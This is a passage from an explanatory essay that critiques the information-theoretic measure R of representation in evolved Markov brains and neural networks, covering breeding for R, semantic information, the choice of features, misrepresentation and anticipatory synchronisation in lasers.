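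Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the neural networks struggled to form memories, but the measurement may have missed some of what the networks stored. To calculate R, the researchers reduced each node's continuous value to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was below zero. They argue that this does not bias the result, but their proof applies to very fine divisions, and this one has only two categories. Discarding detail from M can only lower R or leave it unchanged. If a network stored the block's direction in the difference between 0.2 and 0.8, that information would not count towards R.

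Two further results suggest that the Markov brains used what they stored. As they evolved, their latest sensor readings predicted their next movement less well, so something inside them must increasingly have been guiding it. Their internal states also carried more information about the environment one step earlier than about the present, and more still about two steps earlier, but less about three. This fits a task in which the agent needs at least two readings to detect the block's direction and must then act quickly.

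Albantakis notes that R reached only about 0.6 bits in these agents and concludes that the task does not seem to require much information beyond the sensors. But R is averaged over the whole fall, including the steps before the agent has detected the block. One bit about direction, available just when the agent has to move, could determine whether it succeeds without raising the average much.

### Breeding agents for higher R

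Members of the same research group have since used R as a breeding tool. Schossau and colleagues multiplied each agent's performance score by

R/Rₘₐₓ + 1

where Rₘₐₓ is the highest value R could take. An agent at half the maximum thus had its score multiplied by 1.5. Over 128 runs of the block-catching task, populations bred in this way adapted faster and ended with better average performance than populations selected for performance alone. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, found a similar benefit with other kinds of logic gate. Rewarding R also allowed agents to evolve with far fewer training examples and still perform about as well.

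Schossau and colleagues explain that this might work because a mutation can improve what an agent stores before the agent can use it. Selection for performance alone would not favour such a mutation, and chance might eliminate it. Rewarding R preserves it until a later mutation connects the stored information to the motors. If this is right, R is useful to breeders because it counts information that does not yet guide behaviour, but that is a serious drawback in a definition of representation.

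Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, found that R can also be high early in evolution. They compared Markov brains with two kinds of neural network that feed some of their output back in as input. In the simpler kind, R changed only slightly over the generations. Hintze and colleagues think that these networks hold information about their surroundings by design but have to evolve the ability to use it. Information about one feature tended to be spread over many nodes in the neural networks but fewer in the Markov brains. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, later developed a separate method for locating information spread out in this way.

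### Stored information that guides nothing

R is well above zero for a camera that has photographed a room and now has its lens cap on, although R was supposed to exclude cameras. The sensor is dark, but the memory card still holds information about where the furniture stands. The antelope's lingering alarm would also count as a representation by this measure, since it indicates that a leopard was probably nearby. So would the bacterium's methyl groups, if E is the concentration three seconds ago. Schossau and colleagues accept that an agent might represent an approaching threat and not respond to it. Haugeland and Gładziejewski would deny that such a state is a representation, because they require representations to guide behaviour.

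Albantakis makes the same objection, that R does not show whether the information plays a causal role. A correlation between R and performance across many agents doesn't show this for any one of them. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) divide R by H(E|S) to get a related measure, the share of the remaining uncertainty that the internal state removes. They treat whether the information is used as a separate, causal question that measures of information cannot answer, and recommend intervening on the internal state. Such an intervention would be easy in a simulation. Halfway through a block's fall, one could replace the agent's internal state with its state from another trial in which the sensors read the same but the block was drifting the other way. If the agent uses the stored direction, it should then move the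 wrong way.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this kind of intervention to define semantic information, which is the information a system needs to keep itself in existence. One of their examples is a population of birds that remember where they have hidden food. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match its surroundings, and it would be more likely to die within a year. We can scramble the match to different degrees to find the smallest amount of information that leaves survival unaffected. That amount is semantic, and any further correlation is meaningless to the bird. Information can also have negative value, as in a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

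This excludes the photograph in the camera, but it ties representation closely to survival. If food were so plentiful one winter that no bird needed its stores, accurate memories of those stores would carry no semantic information, even while they guided the birds' search. An ordinary bacterium following a gradient would have some semantic information, because it would get less food if it lost track of the gradient. Requiring that a correlation aid survival therefore doesn't separate reactive organisms from the rest.

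### The choice of features

Marstaller and colleagues had to choose what to include in E, and they reduced the 1,600 possible states of the world during a fall to four features. They admit that this choice reflects their own view of what matters and underestimates what there is to discover. Albantakis objects more generally that the resulting information is meaningful to the investigator but may mean nothing to the agent.

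A poor choice of features for E can also lead experimenters to attribute the wrong content. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety that turns red as it ripens. A brain state that responds only to red would then seem to carry information about ripeness. Experimenters can correct this mistake by including green apples that are ripe. If two features always occur together in an animal's life, however, experimenters can't separate them, and R would be the same whichever feature they put in E. For instance, a theory of content has to specify whether a brain state represents flies or small dark specks, but R can be positive for both.

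The formula for R conditions on the sensors, which is also easy to mistake for subtracting their contribution from the information in M. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) shows that conditioning differs from subtraction because it removes information that two sources share but adds information that they supply only in combination. Suppose an agent tosses a coin internally and has a sensor that lights up when the result matches a coin outside. Neither the result nor the light alone reveals anything about the outside coin, but together they reveal it completely. R is therefore 1 bit, although the agent has stored nothing about the outside coin.

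Something like this seems to happen in the evolved agents. Hintze and colleagues report that the information common to environment, sensors and internal states is mostly negative, which means that R is larger than the plain mutual information between E and M. This is not a serious problem in this task, because a block's earlier position does not reveal its direction until the agent compares it with the present position, and the agent needs memory to make such comparisons. But R is therefore not simply an amount stored inside the agent.

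### A copy that is always wrong

Marstaller and colleagues say that representations, unlike sensor readings, can misrepresent, but their measure, R, does not detect when this happens. If the agent's copy of the hidden coin is always wrong, R is 1 bit, the same as if it were always right, because anyone who knows the pattern can work out the coin from the copy. Similarly, a copy that is right 10 per cent of the time has the same R as one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

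To call the reversed copy wrong, we need a reason to say that one internal state means heads and the other tails. The agent's behaviour could provide that reason. If the agent bets on heads whenever it is in the first state, and loses every time, the state is misleading it. R does not include the bet. R is also an average over many tosses, so it cannot identify the single toss on which a usually reliable copy misled the agent.

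### Applying R to the laser receiver

Calvo and Chialvo remark in *Anticipated synchronization* that when coupling makes one system run ahead of another, an outside observer can see it as forecasting the other. The observer would be right by the measure R. For example, for a laser receiver that runs two seconds ahead of its transmitter, E is the transmitter's brightness in two seconds' time, S is the light now reaching the receiver, and M is the receiver's state. Once the receiver has settled, M matches E, so H(E|S,M) is zero and R equals H(E|S), the uncertainty about the transmitter's future brightness that remains when its present brightness is known.

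This uncertainty is not zero, because the transmitter's future also depends on the light already travelling round its loop. As an invented example, suppose we sort brightness into four levels, and each level is followed two seconds later by one of two levels, equally often. R is then 1 bit, the same as for an agent that perfectly remembers a hidden coin. Stepp and Turvey offered the lasers as a case of anticipation without a model. If we instead let E be the transmitter's present brightness, R is zero for the same receiver in the same state, because the incoming light already supplies E.

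The bit comes from the past, because the receiver has already responded to the signal that is still travelling round the transmitter's loop. Measures of information do not distinguish a future state from a present state that determines it. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) analyses two equations in which one system drives another. Once we know the driver's next state, its present state adds no information about the driven system, even though the driver's present state is what we use in the equations to calculate the driven system's next state.

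Letting S include all the light that has reached the receiver, not just the light arriving now, would exclude the receiver, because its state would then add nothing and R would fall to zero. But the same change would reduce R to zero for every agent that works deterministically, as these Markov brains did, so R would no longer measure memory at all. The starting state and full history of sensor readings fix every later internal state of such an agent. Its copy of the hidden coin, for example, follows from what its sensors registered before someone covered the coin.
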